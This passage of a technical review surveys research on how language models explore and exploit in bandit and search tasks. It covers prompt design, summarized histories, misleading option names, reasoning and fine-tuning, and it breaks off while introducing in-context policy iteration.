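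LinUCB, a version of UCB for such problems, assumes that a user's rating of a movie is a weighted sum of the five taste numbers. It estimates each movie's weights by regression and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain. If the assumption holds, a sufficient summary exists with about 20 numbers per movie, or 600 for 30 movies, most of them entries in a matrix. Nie and colleagues did not try putting these numbers in a prompt because they thought a language model could make little use of them. Instead, their program ran the regression and gave the model a predicted rating and a bonus for each movie, calculated for the current user.

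With raw histories, Flash won none of its comparisons on these tasks and Pro won 7.1%. With the program's predictions, Flash won 46.4% and Pro won 64.3%, and a Flash model trained on LinUCB's choices reached 89.3%, close to LinUCB's own 96.4%. These are the largest gains in the study, but the program also takes over the most work here, since it now generalizes from one user to the next.

To test how much of that work a model can do by itself, Harris and Slivkins remove the need to explore. Their prompts list the reward that every button would have given in every past round and ask only for the best choice now. The basic version has two buttons and a context of two numbers, and each button's average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. GPT-4 was almost perfect on a smaller version with one number and 50 rounds of history, but accuracy fell as the problems grew. GPT-5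 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none of the models did as well as linear regression.

Two kinds of help narrowed the gap. One was a Python interpreter, which let the model write and run code on the history. GPT-4 with the interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without it, but the experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70, instead of under five minutes and a few dollars.

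The other approach was to shorten the history. Harris and Slivkins kept only the past rounds whose contexts were closest to the current one, grouped similar contexts and gave the average reward for each group, or did both. With these methods, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time on a two-button problem with 4,000 past rounds, far too many to fit in its prompt. With five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time with the best method and hardly better than chance with the worst.

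A test with movies from BanditBench shows how much the selection of history can matter. The score is the average rating, out of 5, of the movies that the model recommended to 500 users after 200 past rounds:

| History in the prompt | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All past rounds | 2.73 | 3.46 |
| The 10 most similar past rounds | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Averages for 10 groups of users | 2.59 | 2.45 |

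Linear regression scored 4.06. GPT-5.2 was well ahead of the much smaller GPT-5-nano when the prompt contained all past rounds, but the two were level when it contained only the ten most similar rounds. GPT-5-nano also did better with those ten rounds than GPT-5.2 did with all past rounds. But predicting from the most similar past cases is itself a standard statistical method. Once a program has found those cases, the model has little left to do except see which movies were rated highly in them.

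Linear regression also outperformed the models on a task that did not fit its assumptions. The context is a room described in words, and the actions include petting the animal and using the tool. The rewards follow rules such as a key being valuable if there is a chest on the table, unless the animal is a bear. Such rules are not weighted sums, so regression found the best action only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse with every form of help, and GPT-4o did worst of all with the interpreter. Harris and Slivkins suggest that the models struggled to choose a method for the numerical rewards and to carry it out correctly, even though the rest of the prompt was ordinary language.

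In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) tested another substitute. One program turns each text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and an algorithm such as LinUCB learns from those numbers. When sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, this method often matched or beat prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a fraction of the cost.

Language models did have an advantage in their tests when the reward depended on what a text meant. In the best method, the model predicted each option's reward several times, and a UCB-style rule chose an option using the average and spread of those predictions. This method's regret was 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB and 11.5 for a model that chose directly from the history.

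### A goal or an instruction to explore

The instruction can also suggest to the model that it needs to explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) compares two prompts that differ by only a few words. Both tell the model to maximize its total reward, one by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" and the other by "finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". Only the second implies that the model has something to learn first.

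They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms, using raw histories and randomly drawn success probabilities. With the first wording, the models often committed early to a worse arm. The second wording made exploration clearly more efficient, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models.

They then ran GPT-4 with its better prompt on two-armed bandits with fixed gaps. It was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling at gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 but did poorly at 0.2. A gap of 0.2 takes roughly nine times as many tries to detect as one of 0.6, so a player has to keep returning to an arm that looks slightly worse. An instruction to find the best arm does not specify how long to keep looking. They did not run this test on the other three models.

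Some hints don't help. Sasso and colleagues found in preliminary tests that encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" made no difference. GPT-4 had more suffix failures when its basic prompt included the hint about bandit algorithms described in the previous section than with the basic prompt alone.

A hint can also hurt performance. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on a game with two slot machines. The prompt showed four past plays, and the model then made one or six choices. It did significantly worse than random choice when the prompt told it to reason and choose the machine with fewer plays so far, but better than people when the prompt told it to reason and go by the average payout. With at most six choices, the model had little time to benefit from exploring.

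Sasso and colleagues also tested exploration in a five-by-five grid, where the model moves one square at a time to reach a reward. All four models reached it in at least 95% of attempts when the prompt gave its location. In a harder version, the location was random and hidden, so the model had to search for it. The prompt listed every earlier move. The models either named only their next move, wrote a short plan first, or wrote a plan based explicitly on where they had already been.

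| Success with a hidden reward (%) | Move only | Short plan | Plan based on past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 84 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 68 | 27 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68 | 86 | 86 |

Planning helped the two stronger models and made Gemini 1.0 much worse. GPT-3.5's scores differed by no more than chance would explain over 100 attempts. The models often returned to squares they had already searched, although the prompt recorded all of them. This task has no noise and no averages to calculate, so poor arithmetic cannot explain the failures.

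### What the arms are called

The names of options can carry information about their rewards. In a second set of experiments by Harris and Slivkins, a language model picked a short list of options from a very large set, and the UCB algorithm then learned which option on the list was best. Mistral-7B picked ten titles from a set of 1,682 movies, and UCB earned about 735 points in 1,000 rounds with them, compared with 570 with ten random titles. The model picked its titles before seeing any rewards, using what it already knew about the movies. That knowledge helps only if it matches the rewards.

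*Semantic Bandits*, from August 2026, tests what happens when they don't. Its bandits have three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a run lasts ten turns. The prompt presents the task as a plain bandit, as a choice among fields on a farm, or as recommending clothes to a user in a given climate. The history is a summary. The researchers used four kinds of name:

- **Random strings**, such as "f4tjo5", which carry almost no meaning.
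- **Adjectives**, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful".
- **Ranks**: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- **World knowledge**, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for the farm. The clothing version uses items that suit the climate or do not.

Every kind except the random strings has a helpful version, in which the best arm has the best-sounding name, and a misleading version, in which the names of the best and worst arms are swapped.

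The main results are for rewards without noise, so each arm always gives the same reward and one try reveals it. The score is regret divided by the largest possible regret, so 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. A player who tries each arm once and then stays with the best incurs a regret of 25 on one turn and 50 on another, which is 75 out of a possible 500, or a score of 0.15. Choosing at random scores 0.50 on average.

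| Normalized regret | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.15–0.16 | 0.29–0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.71–0.90 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.29–0.34 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.15 |
| World knowledge, misleading (farm) | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| World knowledge, misleading (clothes) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

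The ranges cover the three scenarios. UCB1, the standard form of UCB, scored 0.15 throughout because it does not use the names. When the names were random strings, Gemini matched it exactly and Qwen3 nearly did.

That match shows only that the models sampled every arm and remembered the best, not that they could handle random variation in rewards. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives a score of 0.15, so Greedy would get it too. In another condition the researchers added noise, but its standard deviation was 12.5, only half the gap between neighboring arms. On the harder button bandit that GPT-4 played, the noise was more than twice the gap.

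With helpful rank names, Qwen3's regret was close to zero, which no player could achieve by exploring. In the plain bandit, it chose "Highest Reward" on every turn. When the names were misleading, following them led to regret of 0.71 to 0.90, much worse than random choice. OLMo's regret was 1.00 in one case, meaning it chose the worst arm on every turn of every run. OLMo explored little even when the names were random strings, so misleading names are only part of its problem.

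It is debatable how unreasonable this is. A model that chooses "Highest Reward" and receives 25 points has seen nothing that contradicts the name, because it doesn't know that another arm gives 75. People also seldom label options falsely. But with ten turns to play, trying each of the other two arms once would lose the model at most 75 points in this bandit, while trusting a false label throughout would lose it 500.

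Gemini's mistakes with clothes are harder to excuse because it had evidence against its assumptions. In one run, it was choosing a shirt for a user in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had earned 25 points, while a midweight T-shirt, which is less warm, had earned 50. Gemini still did not try the tank top, which was the best arm, and called it "objectively the worst choice" for cold weather. It later returned to the flannel on the reasoning that flannel should suit the climate.

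Gemini was also less resistant to misleading ranks when there were more arms. With five arms instead of three, its regret in the plain bandit rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five on average.

The comparison between models is not quite fair, because the researchers limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning, about a hundred words, and gave Gemini no limit. Gemini may have done better partly because it could reason for longer. Each condition also had only ten runs, which is enough to establish a difference as large as 0.03 versus 0.71, but not to rank models with similar scores.

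The effect of the arms' names depends on the form of the history. With misleading ranks as names, Qwen3's regret rose from 0.79 with a summary to 1.00 with a raw history in the plain bandit, and from 0.71 to 0.95 on the farm. With random strings as names, it tried all three arms when given the summary but only about two when given the raw history. The summary lists every arm with the number of times the model has chosen it, so an untried arm stands out.

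### Negative rewards

The researchers also ran the same bandits with average rewards of −25, −50 and −75, which amounts to subtracting 100 from every reward. This does not change the best arm, the gaps between arms, or the regret for any sequence of choices, but the models explored much more.

| Regret with misleading ranks | Plain bandit | Farm | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, positive rewards | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
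| Qwen3-32B, negative rewards | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, positive rewards | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, negative rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

For Qwen3, negative rewards almost canceled the effect of the misleading names. Gemini had less room to improve, but negative rewards improved its worst result, with misleading clothes, from 0.56 to 0.27.

To test whether the sign or the size of the reward was responsible, the researchers forced the first choice to be the arm with the best-sounding name, set its reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched on the next turn. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative. For Gemini, this effect appeared only with clothes. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

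The researchers' explanation is that models learn from ordinary text what rewards usually look like, and so treat a positive number as a success and a negative one as a failure. A simpler rule would produce the same pattern. Suppose a player always picks the arm with the highest value and assumes that an untried arm is worth 0. If the first arm gives 25, it looks better than the untried arms and the player stays with it. If the first arm gives −25, every untried arm looks better and the player tries them all. The prompt could even encourage this comparison, since its template has a place for an average reward beside every arm, including untried ones, and a zero there would suggest that untried arms are worth 0. If this explanation is right, the extra exploration under negative rewards comes from greedy choices rather than deliberate exploration.

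### Warnings in the prompt

*Semantic Bandits* also tests two additions to the prompt. One warns that the names may be misleading and may not match the rewards. The other adds "Make sure to explore" to that warning. The paper does not test this instruction without the warning.

| Regret | No warning | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, misleading ranks, plain bandit | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
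| Qwen3, misleading ranks, clothes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, misleading ranks, clothes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, misleading clothes | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, misleading fields on the farm | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, helpful ranks, plain bandit | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The warning alone usually helped somewhat against misleading names, but not reliably, and in the farm scenario it made Qwen3 worse. It was enough for Gemini, and adding the instruction led to unnecessary exploration. The instruction made the larger difference for Qwen3 and OLMo. With it, they tried nearly every arm in most conditions, so their regret moved toward the regret that comes from trying every arm, whether the names were helpful or not. As the researchers point out, this is not surprising. The instruction removes the choice of whether to explore, which the test was meant to leave to the model.

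### What "can explore" means

One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can explore, if researchers test it again on new runs after selecting it, but they would have to rule out every prompt to show that it cannot. Even the largest studies cover a few dozen prompts. Binz and Schulz, for example, reported in 2023 from a single prompt that a GPT-3 model lacked the human pattern of exploring first and exploiting later. Loya and colleagues changed the prompt and found that regret fell over successive choices, as it does for people. This does not establish that the model explored, because regret can also fall for a greedy player as its averages become more accurate.

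The claim that a model can explore is the easier one to support, but a prompt can make it nearly meaningless. If a program calculates the UCB index for every arm and the prompt says to pick the highest, a model that succeeds has shown only that it can compare numbers. GPT-4's success on the five-arm bandit was stronger evidence, but the model was given a hint, a summary and two requests to reason. A claim about exploration therefore has to include what the program calculated and what the instruction revealed. It also has to rule out the possibility that the names helped the model, since Qwen3 earned its best scores when it did not explore at all.

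Renaming the arms or adding the same number to every reward should make no difference to a player who learns from rewards alone, and UCB1 makes the same choices either way. Qwen3-32B looks like a competent explorer when the arms are named with random strings or the rewards are negative, but like a very poor one when the names are misleading ranks and the rewards are positive, even though the best arm and the gaps between arms are the same in every version. A score from one version would therefore be a poor guide to scores on the others.

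## Why do models stop exploring too early, and what reduces it?

A model can abandon the best arm for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. It may favor whichever arm has given the best rewards so far. It may copy the most frequent action in its prompt, as it would continue a pattern in any other text. Or it may correctly reason that it should try something new but then not do it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested these explanations on the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models.

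### Greedy choices and copied choices

Schmied and colleagues measured exploration by coverage, the share of arms a model has tried at least once. They ran 64 bandits with ten arms for 50 rounds each, more than enough to try every arm. The 2B model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger models tried 65%. Coverage hardly rose after the first ten rounds. Without a chain of thought, all three models tried only about 25% of the arms. With 20 arms, even the largest models reached only 45%.

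A model may try few arms because it is greedy or because it copies its earlier actions. To separate these causes, the researchers generated histories by random play and then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model became more certain of the repeated action the more often it appeared, and chose it 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time but was strongly greedy.

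Schmied and colleagues call this copying "frequency bias" and suspect that it comes from training on text prediction. Larger models mostly lacked the bias but were still greedy. GPT-4's long stretches on one button look like frequency bias too, since that button often did not have the highest average reward. However, Schmied and colleagues tested for the bias only in Gemma models.

### Correct calculations, wrong choices

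The researchers next asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the index of every arm and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest index to the right arm, which it did 87% of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model chose that arm in only 21% of cases. In 58% of cases it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

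These two choices differ only when the arm with the highest index is one the model has never tried. The model's typical mistake was therefore to identify an untried arm as the next choice and then pick one it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. Explaining the algorithm to a model, or getting the model to explain it, may not be enough to make it explore.

Having the program force the 27B model to try every arm once at the start worked better and brought its regret close to UCB's. This was the largest improvement from any of the exploration methods compared, and it shows that the model could use evidence once it had some. The result does not rule out that the model, like Greedy, drops a good arm after an unlucky first sample, because 50 rounds give little time for such mistakes to add up.

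### Does the network settle on a choice too soon?

Another explanation is that the problem lies inside the network. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and there are 720 elements in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game is deterministic, so a combination that fails once will always fail.

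The researchers gave each model 500 attempts and compared the results with records from 29,493 people. People discovered 42 elements on average in 500 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 177. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did about as well as people.

Pan and colleagues examined what guided these choices by scoring each available element for uncertainty, which was high if the player had seldom used it, and empowerment, which was high if it was likely to open up many further combinations. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. They then used a regression to estimate how much each score influenced the player's choices. Both scores influenced people's choices, but empowerment had almost no influence on those of GPT-4o and the Llama models. It had more influence on o1's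 choices than on people's. Raising the temperature made the models try rarely used elements more often but did not make them favor those with higher empowerment, and most of the new combinations failed.

Pan and colleagues then looked for uncertainty and empowerment inside Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as many units, only a few of which are active at once. The unit most correlated with uncertainty was at layer 2 (0.73), and the unit most correlated with empowerment was at layer 72 (0.55). The unit that best predicted the model's choices was at layer 1. The researchers concluded that the model may choose before it has processed an element's longer-term value.

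Switching off the empowerment unit made the model rely on empowerment even less, so that unit affects behavior. Switching off the uncertainty unit made most of the model's answers invalid, which left too little data to analyze.

The evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence that both quantities are present. Later layers can still change the output, so a signal at layer 1 that predicts the choice does not show that the choice is final there. That signal may reflect how often the model has used an element, which is also what the uncertainty score measures.

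The success of reasoning models fits the explanation, because a written chain of thought lets the results of late layers feed into the next pass through the network. But GPT-4o found only 43 elements when asked to reason, reflect and follow a strategy, which was not a significant improvement. Lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some of them.

### How reasoning changes exploration

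Bandit tasks allow a cleaner comparison because knowledge of the world doesn't help. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tasks that psychologists had already run with people. In the simpler one, 45 people had each played 20 ten-round games with two slot machines whose average rewards stayed fixed.

The researchers wanted to distinguish directed exploration, which favors an arm because little is known about it, from random exploration, which comes from noise in the player's choices. They fitted the following rule to each kind of player:

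probability of choosing an arm ∝ exp(β × [Q + φS + ρR])

Here Q is the player's estimate of the arm's average reward, and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. The Kalman filter, a standard statistical method, calculates both from the rewards seen so far. R is 1 if the player chose the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The fit gives values of β, φ and ρ for each kind of player. A low β means that choices are noisier, so there is more random exploration. A positive φ means that uncertainty makes an arm more attractive, which is directed exploration. A positive ρ means that the player tends to repeat its last choice.

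Suppose arm A has an estimate of 10 with uncertainty 1, and arm B has an estimate of 8 with uncertainty 3. Leaving out the tendency to repeat, the values fitted to people (β = 0.44, φ = 1.08) give B a probability of about 52%. With the same β and no directed exploration (φ = 0), B's probability would be about 29%. The values for GPT-4o-mini without reasoning (β = 0.21, φ = −0.26) give about 37%. GPT-4o-mini would still try B fairly often because its choices are noisy, even though B's greater uncertainty lowers the probability.

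The table shows φ and the average total regret for both tasks. The second task has four arms whose rewards drift over 300 rounds.

| Player | φ, two arms | Regret, two arms | φ, drifting arms | Regret, drifting arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 0.11 | 12.7 | −10.46 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 11.0 | −6.06 | 3,686 |
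| Gemini 2.0 Flash, chain of thought | 1.67 | 15.7 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 2.55 | 16.6 | −3.46 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 1.20 | 11.9 | −6.56 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.36 | 19.7 | −4.19 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 1.10 | 15.7 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
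| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In two-armed bandit tasks, reasoning increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration in all five models. Some models showed much more directed exploration than humans.

More exploration did not always reduce regret, and reasoning raised it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The games are too short for extra exploration to help. The two arms differ by about 11 points on average, so a player who tries each arm once and then sticks with the better one loses about 11 points per game. Every regret score in that column is equivalent to choosing the worse arm once or twice.

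In early 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended the same two-armed task to 300 rounds, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, and found that exploration was worthwhile over this longer run. Models with strong reasoning came close to UCB's regret, and reasoning again led to more directed and less random exploration. A separate test found that temperature had no systematic effect on how the models explored, so making text generation more random is not a substitute for reasoning.

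The longer runs also show that reasoning affects models differently. Another fitted number measures how quickly a player explores less as it gains experience, with 0.5 as the theoretical ideal. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 0, so their choices stayed noisy. Reasoning moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.29 to 0.39. But o3-mini scored above 0.5, so it settled too soon on an option that looked best early on.

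### When rewards drift

In the four-armed task, the arms' average rewards start at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In every round, each average moves slightly toward 50 and also shifts by a small random amount. A poor arm can therefore become the best later, and a player who never tries it again will not find out. The human data come from 31 people.

Reasoning reduced regret for all five models in the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash with a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 (regret of 1,532) did about as well as people. Without reasoning, most of the models had about twice as much regret as people did.

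The models reached these scores differently from people. People had a positive φ, meaning they tended to return to arms they had not checked for a while, but every model had a negative φ, even with reasoning. The models also exploited most heavily around round 50 and became more flexible only after the rewards had clearly changed, whereas people exploited at a fairly steady rate.

A player can have a negative φ and still take uncertainty into account. UCB explores by giving uncertain arms a bonus, yet its φ is −9.98. The fitted rule assumes that players know how fast rewards drift and become less sure of an arm the longer they leave it alone. UCB assumes that averages never change, so its bonus for a neglected arm grows only slowly. The models may be making the same assumption. They were told that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time" but not that the averages drift. Telling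 them about the drift would help show whether they cannot track change or just do not expect it.

### What training on bandits changes

Developers can also train a model directly on bandits. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 9B Gemma models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own chains of thought, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that earned more reward.

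Regret fell for both models. The 2B model's coverage first dropped and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the model also chose the most frequent action less often, 35% of the time instead of 70%. Its frequency bias remained high with many repetitions.

Ordinary reward gives a model little direct reason to try something new, so the researchers added a 1-point bonus during training whenever the model chose an untried arm. Coverage rose from 50% to 70%, and regret fell further. Doubling the 2B model's answer limit from 256 to 512 tokens gave it more room to reason and brought it to the level of the trained 9B model. Without chain of thought, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained 2B model that used it.

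Training on recorded UCB runs worked even better and brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's. Nie and colleagues had found similar gains for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Lower regret may not mean better exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on 50-round bandits and tested them for 300 rounds. They trained one version on worked examples of UCB's calculations and the others by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards: the bandit's own reward, a less noisy score based on the chosen arm's true average, or 1 point for each choice that matched UCB's.

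The table gives results for the 7B model on five-armed bandits over 64 runs. The last column is the rate of suffix failures, counted from round 150.

| Player | Average reward | Chose best arm | Chose arm with highest average so far | Abandoned best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
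| Qwen, untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Trained on bandit reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

Every kind of training increased the average reward and made the model choose the best arm more often, but also made it greedier and caused it to abandon the best arm in some runs. The model trained to match UCB had the best average results but abandoned the best arm in more runs than any other trained model, though the counts are small (six runs, compared with three for UCB itself). The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but this doesn't show skill, because it also kept spreading its choices across arms that had done badly.

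This helps reconcile the two studies. Gemma 2B initially tried too few arms and training made it try more, whereas Qwen 7B initially spread its choices too widely and training made it greedier. Both studies trained on 50-round bandits, and in both the model moved toward behavior that yields more reward over 50 rounds. Over that horizon, some exploration increases total reward, but permanently giving up on an arm hardly reduces it.

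### How an average hides an abandoned arm

Suppose each wrong choice loses 1 point. A careful player loses 40 points in every 300-round run. A hasty player loses only 10 points in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it abandons the best arm and loses all 300. Its average loss is 24.5 points, so it looks better than the careful player. Over 3,000 rounds, the careful player's loss would rise only to about 56 points if it grew logarithmically. The hasty player's average loss would rise to about 160, because it never returns to the best arm in the failed runs.

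Chen and colleagues found this kind of split in their trained models. Before training, the share of rounds spent on the best arm varied around a middle value from run to run. After training, the model chose the best arm almost always in some runs and very rarely in others.

The written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB points to a cause. In 98% of cases it used a formula that resembles UCB's, but with one important change:

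- **UCB's bonus:** C × √(ln t / n)
- **The model's bonus:** C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

With the constant C set to 0.5, as it was for UCB in these experiments, UCB's bonus for an arm tried twice grows from 0.54 in round 10 to 0.84 in round 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. With the same constant, the model's bonus stays at 0.37 until it tries the arm again, so it may never return to an arm that starts badly. The altered formula also predicted the model's choices better than the real one did, although the model often made arithmetic errors and usually chose greedily when it departed from the formula.

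Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but miscalculated the result. Chen and colleagues attribute the later change to the reward. Late in a run, UCB itself nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can match most of UCB's choices by being greedy. The rounds in which UCB explores are too few to outweigh the rest.

A model that learns from worked examples can fail on kinds of rewards it didn't see in training. One model trained on rewards of 1 or 0 made systematic errors when rewards were negative, and then often didn't follow its own calculations.

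### Which failures persist in 2026

Newer models no longer show several of the early failures. GPT-5-mini can work out the averages from a raw history, as described earlier. In *Semantic Bandits*, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite sampled every arm when the names were neutral and the rewards had no noise. In Zhang and colleagues' 300-round runs, strong reasoning was enough to come close to UCB on a noisy two-armed bandit without bandit training.

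Models remain weak at choosing what to observe. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from how players use what they have observed. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. The presses earn nothing, so unlike in a standard bandit, there is no conflict between learning and earning.

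A perfect player would name the right button in 67.8% of games. People managed about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, did about as well. The researchers divided each player's shortfall into sampling loss, which is the accuracy lost by pressing uninformative buttons, and inference loss, which is the accuracy lost by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

| Loss, percentage points | Sampling | Inference |
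|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. A lack of reasoning effort does not seem to be the reason, because gpt-oss-20b, the only model whose reasoning length was reported, wrote more when choosing a button to press than when giving its final answer.

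In this game, the best policy is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be biased. The models do this less consistently than people, and GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. This failure is closer to the uniform-like play that GPT-4 showed when it had to give probabilities than to stopping exploration too early.

Models can lose reward by failing to use what they have discovered, as well as by exploring poorly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating how much reward a perfect player could still have earned from what a model had discovered. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than a random player. Yet in one setting, 0.26 of Mistral Large's total regret of 0.33 came from failing to use what it had found, and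 0.07 from failing to discover more.

Some models are also still sensitive to wording. Misleading names cause Qwen3-32B, and sometimes Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to get stuck. For smaller models, a program can still decide when exploration ends. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which needs no training, moves Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from exploration to exploitation by raising a setting on a fixed schedule.

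The most direct test of early stopping is how often a model abandons the best arm on a long, noisy bandit with many arms, the setting where GPT-4 failed. None of these 2026 studies reports this for reasoning models. Near-UCB regret on two arms doesn't rule out early stopping, because Chen and colleagues' trained models also matched UCB on average but abandoned the best arm in some runs.

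## Can prompted models improve a solution or policy over repeated attempts?

A bandit has only a few options, so a player can try them all. Many problems have too many possible solutions for that. For example, there are about 180,000 different round trips through ten towns, so a player looking for the shortest has to use the results of past attempts to come up with shorter trips.

Researchers use the same prompting loop as before to test whether models improve over repeated attempts. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares this loop with classical optimization. A classical optimizer adjusts its internal numbers after every result, whereas in the loop a new result can change only the language model's prompt. The surrounding program determines what goes into the prompt, and in some designs it also selects the best option.

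### In-context policy iteration

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Policy iteration is a classical method for improving one. It estimates how much reward each action would lead to if the player followed the current policy afterwards, switches to the action with the highest estimate, and repeats with the new policy.

Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, divided this work between a program and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Before each real move, they simulate every possible action:

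1. The program picks past experiences with that action and puts them in a prompt.
2. The model predicts from these examples whether the attempt would end, what reward would follow and what the next situation would be. Each prediction is a separate call.
3. The program shows the model parts of the eight most recent attempts, and the model continues them with a next action.
4. These steps repeat until the model predicts that the attempt is over. The program then adds up the predicted rewards, counting later ones less.

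The program takes the action with the highest total. In the simplest task, the player stands on one of eight positions in a row and can move left, move right or try the current position, which gives a reward of 1 only at position 4. Suppose the player is at position 2 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. If the model predicts two moves right and then a successful try, the reward arrives on the third step and counts as 0.8² = 0.64. Starting with a move left adds two steps, so the same reward counts as 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Trying position 2 ends the attempt with no reward. The program therefore moves right.

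In step 3, the model only imitates recent attempts. But the program's choice is usually a little better than those attempts, and that choice is added to the record. The model then imitates better play, which also improves the estimates.

| Task | What the player does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Moves along eight positions and tries one | 1 at position 4 |
| Distractor chain | The same, but also sees a meaningless random number | 1 at position 4 |
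| Maze | Crosses a 3-by-3 grid with obstacles | 1 at the goal |
| Mini catch | Moves a paddle under a falling ball | 1 for a catch |
| Mini invaders | Shoots at two descending aliens | 1 per alien |
| Point-mass | Speeds up or slows down an object on a line | 1 for stopping near the middle |

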